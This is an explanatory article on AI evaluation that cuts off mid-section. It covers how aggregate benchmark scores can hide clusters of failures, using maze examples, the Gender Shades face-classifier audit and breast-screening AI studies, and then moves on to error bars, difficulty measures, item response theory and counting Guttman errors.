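# Tasks and task instances in AI evaluation: how one benchmark score can hide clusters of failure

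## What a task, an instance and a benchmark score are

In AI evaluation, a task is a kind of problem, such as finding a way through a maze or playing chess, and a task instance is one concrete case of it, such as a particular maze or a game against a particular opponent. Evaluators run a system on a number of instances and usually report a single score for all of them. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, the Cambridge researcher John Burden (2024) asks what such a score can mean for Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He asks whether the machine would be "good at chess" if it could defeat a world champion but would lose to an amateur.

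Two things in this hypothetical case trouble Burden. The losses might form a cluster, so that the machine does badly against a whole group of opponents while its overall record stays high. They would also contradict the order of difficulty people expect, since a player with a low Elo rating (a number computed from past results) should be easier to beat than a champion.

### Tasks and instances in symbols

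Burden sets the matter out in a short notation, following Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty*. A task M is a set of instances, and the Greek letter μ stands for any one of them. Instances differ in certain features, which Burden writes as a list of parameters, so that

μ = M(x₁, …, xₙ).

Setting a value for each of a task's parameters specifies one instance. For a maze, the parameters are the width, height, wall layout and goal position. The task space is the set of all instances that these parameters can describe.

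The list of parameters must be complete, so that each set of values gives exactly one instance. If two different mazes fit the same values, a parameter is missing. Width and height alone are not enough, and neither are the four parameters above if the starting point also varies from maze to maze. Burden treats this requirement as a convenient way to refer to individual instances. It also matters in practice, because failures caused by an unrecorded feature will look random.

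Evaluators have no general theory for deciding which features to write down. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues contrast AI research with aeronautics, where engineers can change the wind speed or the angle of descent in a simulation and know from physics how the change affects the aircraft. They argue that AI researchers mostly choose their tasks case by case, without much understanding of how one relates to another.

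Even small mazes make up a vast task space. A ten-by-ten grid has 180 places where a wall can stand between neighbouring cells. Each place is either open or closed, which gives 2¹⁸⁰ layouts, or about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴, before counting different goals. Many of these mazes have no solution, but nobody will ever run a system on more than a tiny share of the rest.

In chess, Burden treats a game against a specific opponent as an instance. The opponent is then the main parameter, and others could include the colour of the pieces, the time limit and the opening position. People and many programs don't play the same game twice, but Burden's scheme can allow for this by letting the result of an instance vary between attempts. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) defines an instance more narrowly, as the task with all its randomness fixed, like a program run with a set random seed. A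 rematch in which the opponent happens to choose different moves would then count as a new instance. Burden's broader definition is more convenient for finding out which players a chess program loses to.

The instance distribution, p_M, describes how often each instance occurs. It is separate from the task, so two evaluators can both test maze solving even if one draws only solvable mazes and the other only mazes below a certain size. The distribution may follow what occurs naturally, or an evaluator may deliberately weight it towards the instances that matter most. It can also shift between a system's training and its use, which Burden gives as one reason systems behave unexpectedly after release.

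The system under test has the symbol π. When π attempts μ, the response R(π, μ) is the numerical result of the attempt: for a maze, 1 if the system reaches the goal within the time limit and 0 if it does not. R can also hold several numbers at once, for example one for success and one for safety. Because many systems act differently from one attempt to the next, Burden works with the expected value of the response,

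ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)],

which is the instance performance. If a system gets through one maze in 15 of 20 attempts, the estimate of ψ for that system on that maze is 0.75.

### From solving a problem to doing well on it

The distinction between a task and its instances comes from the theory of computation, where a task is usually called a "problem". *Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979) defines a problem as a general question with some parameters left open, together with a statement of what a solution must look like. Fixing the parameters gives an instance. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the parameters are a set of cities and the distance between each pair, and a solution is the shortest round tour. The book gives an instance with four cities and six distances. Its shortest tour is 27 units long, but knowing this doesn't help find the shortest tour of any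 other set of cities.

They count an algorithm as solving a problem only if it is guaranteed to produce a solution for every instance, so a program that finds the shortest tour on almost every map does not solve the travelling salesman problem. One of the opening examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* is the problem of deciding whether White has a winning strategy from a given chess position on an n by n board. Each instance is a position and doesn't specify an opponent, because a winning strategy has to work against every reply.

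That standard would answer Burden's question, because under it a machine that loses to amateurs has not solved chess, however many champions it beats. But AI research has largely given up the standard, for reasons that *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes. Some games, such as English draughts, have complete solutions, but many other problems are so hard that researchers measure the size of the error instead of requiring perfect answers. Many systems are also too complex for anyone to work out their behaviour from the code. Evaluators therefore run the system, record what it does and usually average the results.

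Instead of the average, an evaluator could use the same results to report the worst case, which is the lowest performance on any instance in the set, or the best case, which is the highest. The worst case is closest in spirit to Garey and Johnson's definition, and a single opponent that the machine cannot beat would be enough to make it low. Hernández-Orallo warns that when researchers pick the problems on which they test their own method, the average they report can really be a best case.

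Hernández-Orallo defines tasks with many instances because solving one instance is different from having a policy, a way of acting that gives acceptable results across the whole task. For example, 6/3 and 1252/626 both equal 2, so a program that always prints 2 gets a perfect score on a test that consists of either one alone. If the test includes enough other divisions, always printing 2 no longer works, and the system needs a policy.

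Hernández-Orallo scores results from 0 to 1 and counts a policy as acceptable if its expected result is at least 1 − ε, where the evaluator sets the tolerance ε. As Hernández-Orallo notes, an acceptable policy can still do terribly on a few instances.

Researchers have tested many animals, including a dolphin and a sea lion, on a task in which the animal has to pick whichever of two panels has fewer dots. The dots vary in size. Hernández-Orallo describes a program that does this task without counting. It samples 100 random points on each panel, estimates how dark the panel is and picks the lighter one. The program scores 0.8675, above the 80% that many of the animal studies count as success. It fails on pairs in which the panel with fewer dots has much larger ones and so is darker. More sampling would only make it pick the wrong panel more consistently on those pairs. These pairs form a small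 failure cluster, a group of instances that share a feature and on which a system does much worse than its overall score.

### Benchmarks and aggregate scores

A benchmark is a collection of instances with a rule for scoring the results. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) describes it as a dataset and metrics that represent a task, and uses the term "construct validity" for how well they fit the claim researchers want to make.

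The vocabulary varies between communities. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network for AI measurement, calls an instance in a test a "test item" (or "sample", or "example") and one attempt at it a "trial". It calls the whole set an "evaluation", but notes that others would call this a benchmark. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, reviewers recorded how each benchmark defined its task and, separately, what a single item looked like. Where a benchmark stores its task as a table, each item is one row.

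Getting from rows to a score takes two rounds of averaging. For each instance, the evaluator averages the results of the attempts, which gives an estimate of ψ. Then the evaluator averages those estimates over all N instances in the benchmark:

aggregate score = (1/N) × [ψ̂(π, μ₁) + … + ψ̂(π, μ_N)],

where the hat marks an estimate. With one attempt per instance and a pass-or-fail result, this is simply the share of instances that the system passes. The same formula covers an image classifier, with R = 1 for a correct label, and a game-playing program, with R as the points it collects. Burden describes the aggregate score as an estimate of something larger, the expected result over the whole task when p_M governs how often each instance comes up:

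Ψ(π, M) = E[ψ(π, μ)], with μ drawn from p_M.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two meanings of a benchmark score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on only the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have given a different result. Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators often report one accuracy figure without saying which they mean.

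The wider reading depends on the test items resembling the rest of the task, but they often cover only a small part of it. Burden's example is HELM, a large suite of tests for language models. At the time of the analysis, its test of sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is favourable, used only one dataset of English film reviews. Burden imagines a program with no grasp of sentiment that identifies the film, looks up its average rating online and answers "positive" if the rating is high enough. Such a program might score quite well. HELM's designers acknowledge many such gaps, and Burden considers the suite better than standard practice.

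Chess scores are usually not based on a fixed list of instances. Hernández-Orallo puts matches between players in a separate category from problem benchmarks because the results depend on who else takes part. An Elo rating is still an aggregate score. It combines the results of many games against many opponents into one number, which does not by itself show which opponents the player beat.

### Performance and capability

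An aggregate score measures performance, which is how well a system did on a particular set of instances. A capability is a lasting property of the system that explains which instances it can handle. Evaluators infer capabilities from the system's results. For mazes, a capability could be the largest size that the system reliably solves.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives an example in which changing the mix of instances lowers a system's accuracy from 62% to 40%, while its estimated ability stays at 4.3. Burden wants evaluators to report capabilities for this reason, and because a score of 80% means little to someone who does not know whether the test was easy. But nobody can observe a capability directly. Evaluators have to infer it from performance, which requires knowing what each instance demands of the system.

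## How an average hides a group of failures

An aggregate score estimates a system's expected result over a whole task. Burden writes the expected result as an integral over the instance distribution,

Ψ(π, M) = ∫ p_M(μ) ψ(π, μ) dμ,

in which each instance contributes its own performance, ψ(π, μ), in proportion to how often it occurs. The mean over the test instances is an estimate of this integral.

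Very different patterns of success and failure can add up to the same mean. Splitting the task into groups makes this easier to see.

### The score as a weighted sum

Suppose every instance belongs to exactly one of K groups. The integral then splits into K parts, one for each group. If w_k is the share of instances that fall in group k, and s_k is the system's average success within that group, each part equals w_k × s_k, and

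Ψ(π, M) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K.

The same equation holds for a test, with w_k as the group's share of the test instances.

An invented test has 1,000 mazes, 50 of which contain loops, meaning paths that lead back to where they began without retracing any steps. One system solves 98% of the mazes without loops but only 10% of those with loops, as might happen with a program that follows one wall and can end up circling forever. Its score is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 10% = 93.6%. A second system solves 93.6% of both kinds and gets the same score. If people then use both systems in a place where 40% of the mazes have loops, and the success rates on each kind stay the same, the first system will solve 62.8% of the mazes and the second will solve 93.6%.

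| | Share of test | Share in use | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | 95% | 60% | 98% | 93.6% |
| Mazes with loops | 5% | 40% | 10% | 93.6% |
| Score on the test | | | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Success in use | | | 62.8% | 93.6% |

The first system's score falls by 30.8 points although the system itself has not changed. The drop equals the change in the share of loop mazes (35 points) times the gap in success rate between the two kinds of maze (0.88). The second system has no such gap, so the mix of mazes does not affect its score.

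The first system's failure on loops lowered its test score by only 4.4 points, compared with a system that solves 98% of everything. A group can never lower a score by more than its own share of the test. So a system that scores 93.6% could be failing every instance in any group that makes up 6.4% of the test or less, and even a system that scores 99% could be failing every instance in a group that makes up 1%.

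The spread of the results does not show whether failures are grouped. When each result is a pass or a fail, the variance is s(1 − s), where s is the score, so two systems with the same score have the same variance. Burden similarly points out that high variance on HELM, a suite of language model tests, might mean that some unrecorded feature affects performance, or that the model is erratic.

One reason to expect failures to come in groups is that deep learning models often pick up features that predict the right answer on average but have no causal connection to it, such as the background of a photograph (*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, 2026). Where such a feature no longer predicts the answer, accuracy can drop sharply. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) mention an image classifier that seemed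 excellent at recognising ships and horses but was relying on the surroundings and on watermarks that named the source of the picture.

### The face classifiers

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female (*Gender Shades*, 2018). Two existing collections of face photographs consisted mostly of people with lighter skin (79.6% and 86.2%), so the researchers built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high proportion of women, and the countries covered both ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The researchers grouped the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker.

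The table shows each group's share of the new collection and of IJB-A, an older one released by the US government, and then each program's error rate on the new collection.

| Group | Share of new collection | Share of IJB-A | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 4.4% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 16.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
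| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | | | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the problem with two of these figures, 34.5% and 0.8%, both for Face++, which classified 90% of the faces correctly overall. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people but accounted for between 61.0% and 72.4% of all the errors, depending on the program.

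Splitting the results by one feature at a time would have shown only part of this. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but that figure is an average of 34.5% for the women and 0.7% for the men.

The mix of groups in the older collection, IJB-A, could have made these programs look more accurate. If IBM's error rates for the four groups stay the same and only the groups' shares change to those of IJB-A, the weighted sum falls from 12.1% to about 5.1%. IBM's actual error rate on IJB-A would be different because the photographs in that collection vary more in pose and lighting, but the calculation isolates the effect of the mix.

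Poorer photo quality in the African portraits is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and high-resolution and the members' skin types varied widely. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rates, from 23.8% to 36.0%, and Microsoft's program made no mistakes on anyone else. This does not prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may go along with face shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data. The figures describe products sold in 2017 and do not show how such software performs now.

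### Groups that a test misses

Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the errors on darker-skinned women because they had deliberately included enough of them. A randomly drawn test may contain nobody from a small group. If a group makes up 1% of cases, the chance that 200 independent draws all miss it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. An evaluator needs 299 draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one case from the group.

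One or two instances are too few to measure how well a system handles a group. A system that solves half of the instances in a group has a one in four chance of solving both of two randomly chosen ones. Such lucky results are more likely to mislead developers when they try many versions of a system and keep whichever does best. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares ways of correcting models that rely on misleading features. Most of its datasets had only two validation examples for each minority group. Developers use validation examples to choose between versions before the final test, so an extensive search could settle on a model that had classified both correctly by luck. The validation results were consistently much better than the final test results, even though the study used average accuracy per group, a measure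 meant to keep small groups from being overlooked.

A larger sample solves this problem only if the group can enter the sample. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that many large collections of face photographs start with software that finds faces in pictures, and that any systematic error in that software affects who ends up in the benchmark. If the software regularly misses a certain kind of face, collecting more pictures in the same way will not fill the gap. The common practice of splitting a dataset at random into a training part and a test part has the same weakness, because anything missing from the dataset is missing from both parts. Burnell and colleagues warn that a random split does not guarantee that the test covers the range of situations that matter.

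### Why the groups multiply

An evaluator who knows that loops matter can add more mazes with loops. Choosing which mazes to add is harder when nobody knows which features matter. Suppose mazes differ in six features, such as width, number of loops and distance to the goal, and each feature has ten possible values. That gives a million combinations, and a test of 1,000 mazes can include at most one in a thousand of them. A seventh feature with ten values would raise the total to ten million.

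This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. Burden notes that AI researchers know it well from training, but that it also affects evaluation, because the number of test instances needed for a fixed level of coverage grows exponentially too. The problem is worse for systems that accept any request in ordinary language, because people can combine tasks freely. Burden's example is solving a mathematical equation through poetry in Latin.

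Finding a group of failures among a million combinations can take far fewer than a million tests. If failures depend on one feature, as with the loops, 1,000 mazes spread evenly over ten values give 100 mazes for each value, which is plenty to notice a success rate of 10%. If failures depend on two features together, each of the 15 pairs of features has 100 combinations of values, with about ten mazes for each combination. With three features together, the average is one maze per combination. So a modest test can reveal simple groups if someone has recorded the right features, but it will reveal almost nothing about failures that need several conditions at once.

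Burden answers that evaluators would not need to include everything if they understood which features of an instance cause success or failure. For instance, a system that fails because a maze is too large should also fail on other mazes of that size, whatever their colour. This is reasonable, but it makes the evaluation depend on a theory of the task, and an unexpected cluster of failures means that theory was wrong.

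### What error bars cover

Error bars might seem to offer some protection. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. For n independent questions with pass-or-fail results and a mean score s̄, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one draw to another, is

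SE = √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n).

Both maze systems scored 93.6% on 1,000 mazes, so each score has a standard error of 0.77 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 92.1% to 95.1%. This interval accounts for chance variation in which mazes were drawn, assuming that future mazes come from the same distribution as the test mazes. The first system's score in use, 62.8%, is far below the interval because the distribution of mazes has changed.

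The formula can also underestimate the uncertainty in a score, because it assumes that each question is drawn independently. Many tests include sets of related questions, such as several about the same passage of text, and a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get more than one of them wrong. Miller calls such a set a cluster. It differs from a failure cluster because its questions are grouped by how the test was written, whether or not a system does badly on them.

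To correct for this, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

The sum includes all pairs of different questions i and j in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If the two results in a pair tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and the ordinary formula is about right.

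If the 1,000 mazes came from 100 wall layouts with ten goals each, and a system always solved either all ten versions of a layout or none, the test would contain only 100 independent results. The standard error would be about 2.4 points instead of 0.77, and the interval would run from roughly 89% to 98%. The evidence about loops would also be weaker, because the 50 loop mazes might come from only five layouts.

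Miller measured the effect on real tests with Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Its questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each, but only 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H. Repeated attempts at the same question need similar care, because twenty attempts at one maze improve the estimate for that maze but can't replace attempts at twenty different mazes.

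Miller concludes that Meta's published confidence intervals for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating such intervals, most evaluations still come without any error bars.

### The breast-screening system

In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), McKinney and colleagues tested a Google system that looks for cancer in mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. They used a large representative set of cases from the UK and a large American set with a higher proportion of cancers than in ordinary screening. Compared with the original human readings, the system reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points in the American data and 1.2 points in the British data.

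The system also did better overall than six radiologists. But Burnell and colleagues report that a breakdown of the errors showed it had missed various cancers that all six had found. The researchers could not easily explain why. Because the missed cancers have no known common feature, it is unclear whether they formed a failure cluster or were isolated misses. They still show that a system with a better average can fail on cases that every expert in the comparison got right.

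Other mammography studies have found a similar mixture. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined a system that scores each examination from 1 to 10. At the same rate of false alarms, the system detected 68.3% of cancers and the first human reader detected 68.6%. Yet 69 of the 949 cancers that screening had found did not get the top score. Both radiologists had flagged 48 of these, and only one had flagged the other 21. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* compared the cancers that AI missed with those that people missed. Masses were the most common type in both groups, at 40.5% and 41.6%, so lesion type alone would not have identified the AI's failures in advance.

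In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of Google's system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. They followed the women's records for 39 months to find out who had cancer. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Kelly and colleagues then simulated using the system in place of the second of the two people who normally read each mammogram. The combination of one person and the AI found 231 cancers that two people had missed, but missed 40 that two people had found. Of those 40, 35 were of the more dangerous kind. The change is clearly favourable overall, but a detection rate alone would not show that the combination missed some cancers that two people had found.

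Kelly and colleagues also ran the system at 12 screening sites in London, without letting it influence anyone's care. The result resembles the one from the loop mazes. Using data from around 2016, they had set the level of suspicion at which the system recommends calling a woman back for more tests. By the trial in the winter of 2023–24, that threshold was too low. At the two services that ran the sites, the AI would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to adjust the threshold after about two weeks.

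The older data had shown a sign of trouble. The system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. But only about 4% of the mammograms came from the newer scanner, so the difference added roughly 0.2 points to the overall recall rate. The newer scanner came into wider use in the following years.

The scanner is probably only part of the explanation. Even if every image in the London trial had come from the newer model, the older data would predict a recall rate of about 10.9%, lower than the rate at either service. Kelly and colleagues also point to changes in the mix of cases and in how the human readers behaved. The system remained good at ranking suspicious images above harmless ones, which is why a new threshold could correct much of the problem.

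Kelly and colleagues saw no notable difference between the AI and the first reader for most of the groups they checked, including those defined by age, ethnicity and breast density. But some of these comparisons rest on very few cancers. Of the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity in the data, only 21 had cancer. They estimate that a study needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, from a single group to measure the detection rate in that group to within five percentage points. A study of more than 100,000 women can therefore still include too few from one group to rule out a failure cluster there.

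### When the mean is the right number

The mean score is still enough to compare systems if future instances come from the same distribution as the test and every failure does equal harm, because the expected harm then depends only on the mean. Over 1,000 mazes, each of the two systems would fail about 64 times. Someone who pays one pound for each failure has no reason to prefer either system, and should choose the first if its score were even slightly higher.

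The mean is also practical because an evaluator can estimate it from a random sample without knowing which features matter, whereas a breakdown by group requires someone to choose the groups and label the instances. Burnell and colleagues, who want more detailed reporting, accept that aggregate scores give a quick impression and allow simple comparisons. Burden agrees that a system that scores 80% on a test is probably better than one that scores 50% on it.

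The argument depends on both conditions, though. When failures differ in cost, the expected cost per instance becomes

w₁c₁(1 − s₁) + … + w_K c_K(1 − s_K),

where c_k is the cost of a failure in group k. If getting lost in a maze with loops costs ten pounds instead of one, the first system's failures on the test cost £469 and the second's about £93, although their scores are identical.

Breast screening shows how badly accuracy can mislead when all errors count equally. Only 1.7% of the women in the study by Kelly and colleagues had cancer, so a program that never recalled anyone would be right 98.3% of the time, while the AI system and the first human reader would both be right about 94% of the time. No screening service would choose the program that never recalls anyone, because a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary appointment. Medical studies therefore report cancer detection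 and the rate of false alarms separately.

The other condition, that test and use share a distribution, comes closest to holding when an organisation tests a system on a random sample of its own recent cases and then uses it on the next ones. Public benchmarks are usually further from this, because the people who assembled them chose the weights. Burnell and colleagues point out that BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models, gives a sports-understanding task as much influence on the overall score as a causal-reasoning task. The choice of tasks can also change which model ranks first. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the results of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, and averaged them over different selections of tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models ranked first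 at least once.

It is hard to say how often both conditions hold in practice, but the available evidence is not encouraging. Researchers at Princeton University, who ran 14 leading models through more than 500 benchmark runs, cite a growing number of field reports of AI agents doing worse in use than their benchmark scores suggested. Breast screening should be one of the easier cases, since the task is narrow, the samples are large and the London trial took place at two of the services that had supplied the older data. Even there, some errors are much more serious than others, and the distribution had changed enough within eight years to require a new threshold.

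Even when both conditions hold for the organisation that runs a system, they may not hold for the people who use it. A company that processes a fixed mix of faces might reasonably care about its total number of errors, but a darker-skinned woman who used the Face++ program in 2017 faced an error rate closer to 34.5% than to 10%. A clinic with only the newer scanner would be in a similar position. In a competitive game, the distribution can also change in response to the system, because an opponent who discovers a weakness can aim for it in every game.

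## What it means for failures to break the order of difficulty

Nobody can test a system on every instance it will meet, so people use the order of difficulty to predict how it will do on the rest. If a program finds its way through large, winding mazes, most people will trust it with small ones. Burden's question about Deep Blue is unsettling because a victory over a world champion seems to make a test against amateurs unnecessary. The inference from hard to easy works only if success never rises as instances get harder. An order violation, in which a system fails an easier instance and passes a harder one, is a counterexample.

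The order of difficulty also affects which failures people accept. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares two calculators. An ordinary pocket calculator cannot multiply numbers with more digits than it can hold, but people still regard it as a general tool for multiplication. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not seem general. It might get 4,826 × 9,134 right and fail on 3 × 5, so its success with large numbers would not show that it could multiply small ones.

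The inference from success on harder tasks to success on easier ones usually holds only on average. If a program solves 90% of the mazes at one level of difficulty, and its success rate falls steadily as difficulty rises, it should solve at least 90% at every easier level. But the mazes it fails to solve at an easier level could all be ones with loops.

### Four ways to rank instances

A difficulty measure ranks instances from easy to hard. The evaluator has to choose it independently of the system being tested, because no system could violate an order built from its own results.

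The most familiar measure of difficulty is how well people do, or how well teachers and experts expect them to do. Some benchmarks for language models label their questions with a school grade or an expert rating. These labels are easy to interpret, but they require people who can solve or judge the instances. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, warns that a test calibrated on people or on current AI systems becomes circular or soon becomes too easy. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared several human measures on the same questions and found that they can disagree.

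An evaluator can instead calculate difficulty from features of the instance, such as the size of a maze, the length of the shortest path to the goal or the number of carries in a sum. This takes almost no effort and works for instances that nobody has tried. But two features can give opposite rankings. The sum 4,321 + 1,234 has more digits than 95 + 7 but needs no carries, while the shorter sum needs two. A feature can also matter in one set of questions and not in another. Kordi and colleagues compared the number of reasoning steps in a solution with how hard the problem was for language models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49 for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and −0.08 for the harder ones in MATH.

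A third measure of difficulty is how other systems performed on the same questions. Kordi and colleagues took published results from more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and used them to rank the questions by difficulty. Models from the Qwen3 family, whose results were not used in the ranking, also did worse at each step up in difficulty.

This kind of ranking depends on which systems were tested. When Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied the method to programs that play Atari video games, Tennis ranked as the hardest game, yet weaker programs were more likely than stronger ones to reach human level at it. This may be because a program can avoid losing many points by never serving.

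Deriving difficulty from the results of other systems is less reliable if those systems share a weakness. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 language models on commonsense questions, and the weaker open-weight models failed largely the same ones. An evaluator who derived difficulty from those models would label these questions as hard. Another model with the same weakness could then fail them without breaking the order of difficulty, even if people found the questions trivial.

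The fourth measure is the computation needed to find a solution, which Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Stochastic Tasks*, derives from a search through all possible programs. There are about 2ᴸ programs of length L bits. If each of them runs for S steps, trying them all takes about 2ᴸ × S steps. The difficulty of a task is the logarithm of this number,

difficulty = L + log₂ S,

for the program that makes the sum smallest while still doing the task acceptably. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps gives a difficulty of 20 + 10 = 30, which corresponds to about a billion steps of search. In principle, this measure applies even to tasks that no person or machine has ever solved.

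Ranking the instances within a task by difficulty is harder. Dividing 13,528 by 13,528 looks easier than dividing 1,252 by 626, but a general division procedure may need more steps for it. It looks easier because people have a shortcut for dividing equal numbers, so the ranking depends on which shortcuts a procedure includes. Equal numbers don't make every calculation easier, since they provide no such shortcut for raising 13,528 to the power of 13,528.

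Hernández-Orallo therefore considers only programs that do the whole task with the fewest resources at some level of tolerance for errors. The difficulty of an instance is the smallest resource requirement among the ones that get it right. A program that has only memorised one answer does not qualify. An instance that needs special treatment counts as hard, because the programs that do well on the rest of the task will not get it right until the tolerance becomes very low.

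A full search of this kind is impractical, so *Artificiality's First Exam* approximates it with a small language model, Qwen3-14B, as a reference machine. In the test, systems have to continue a sequence. Hernández-Orallo looks for the hint with the fewest bits of information that lets the reference machine continue the sequence correctly. A more predictable hint has fewer bits. The sequence's difficulty is the number of bits in the hint plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the machine processes. Twelve language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, attempted 51 sequences. Their average success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

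That is a good result for a ranking that used neither human scores nor the scores of the 12 models. But a much simpler measure, the unpredictability of the visible part of the sequence, already gave −0.68. The choice of reference machine also matters. With a smaller model from the same family, Hernández-Orallo found working hints for only 32 sequences, and the difficulties were generally higher. Because the reference machine is itself a language model, it may share weaknesses with the systems under test.

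### The characteristic curve

Once the instances are ranked by difficulty, an evaluator can plot the system's success rate against difficulty, which gives its characteristic curve. The aggregate score is the average height of this curve, weighted by the share of instances at each level of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, draws curves for two systems, one better on easy tasks and the other better on hard tasks, with equal areas under them. Which system is preferable depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

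Item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for educational tests, describes such curves with a formula. In its two-parameter logistic model, the chance that a system passes an instance is

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the system's ability and b is the instance's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. The instance's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of success changes when ability and difficulty are close. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.

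When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. With a = 1, a system whose ability is two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance, and one whose ability is two units below has a 12% chance. With a = 3, these chances become 99.8% and 0.2%. A system's characteristic curve plots its chance of success against difficulty b, and falls from near 100% to near 0%. If we instead fix the instance and vary ability θ, we get a rising curve, which psychologists call the item characteristic curve.

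*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* points out that a system with an ability of 4 passes only about half of the instances of difficulty 4. If the slope parameter a of the logistic success curve is 1, the system reaches a 95% success rate only on instances about 2.9 units easier. In a 1927 passage quoted in Hernández-Orallo's *From Tasks to Tests* (2017), Edward Thorndike made a related distinction between "altitude", the difficulty at which a test-taker reaches a given success rate, and "area", the total number of tasks done correctly.

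An evaluator often has to estimate both the abilities and the difficulties from a table of passes and failures. One method starts with a guess at the abilities, such as the number of correct answers, and finds the values of a and b that best fit the table. It then uses those values to improve the ability estimates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. This works well with thousands of students and a few dozen questions, but AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and far fewer test-takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* The estimation methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings when the set of models was small or had an unusual spread of abilities.

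The formula also assumes the order that an evaluator may want to check. As long as a is positive, the chance of success always falls as b rises, so a logistic curve fitted to a system that fails easy mazes and solves hard ones will still slope smoothly downwards. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo plot the observed success rates as well as the fitted curves, so readers can see any departure from the assumption.

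### Counting violations

The simplest check is to count order violations directly. Suppose two systems each attempt the same ten mazes, ranked from easiest to hardest, and 1 stands for a success and 0 for a failure:

- first system: 1111110000
- second system: 1011001110

Both systems score 6 out of 10. The first solves the six easiest mazes and fails the rest, which psychologists call a Guttman pattern, after Louis Guttman. A Guttman error is a pair of instances in which the test-taker fails the easier one and passes the harder one. The first system makes no such errors. The second fails maze 2 but solves five harder ones, which makes five errors. Its failures on mazes 5 and 6 add three each, because it solves mazes 7, 8 and 9. Its failure on maze 10 adds none, since no maze is harder, so the total is 11.

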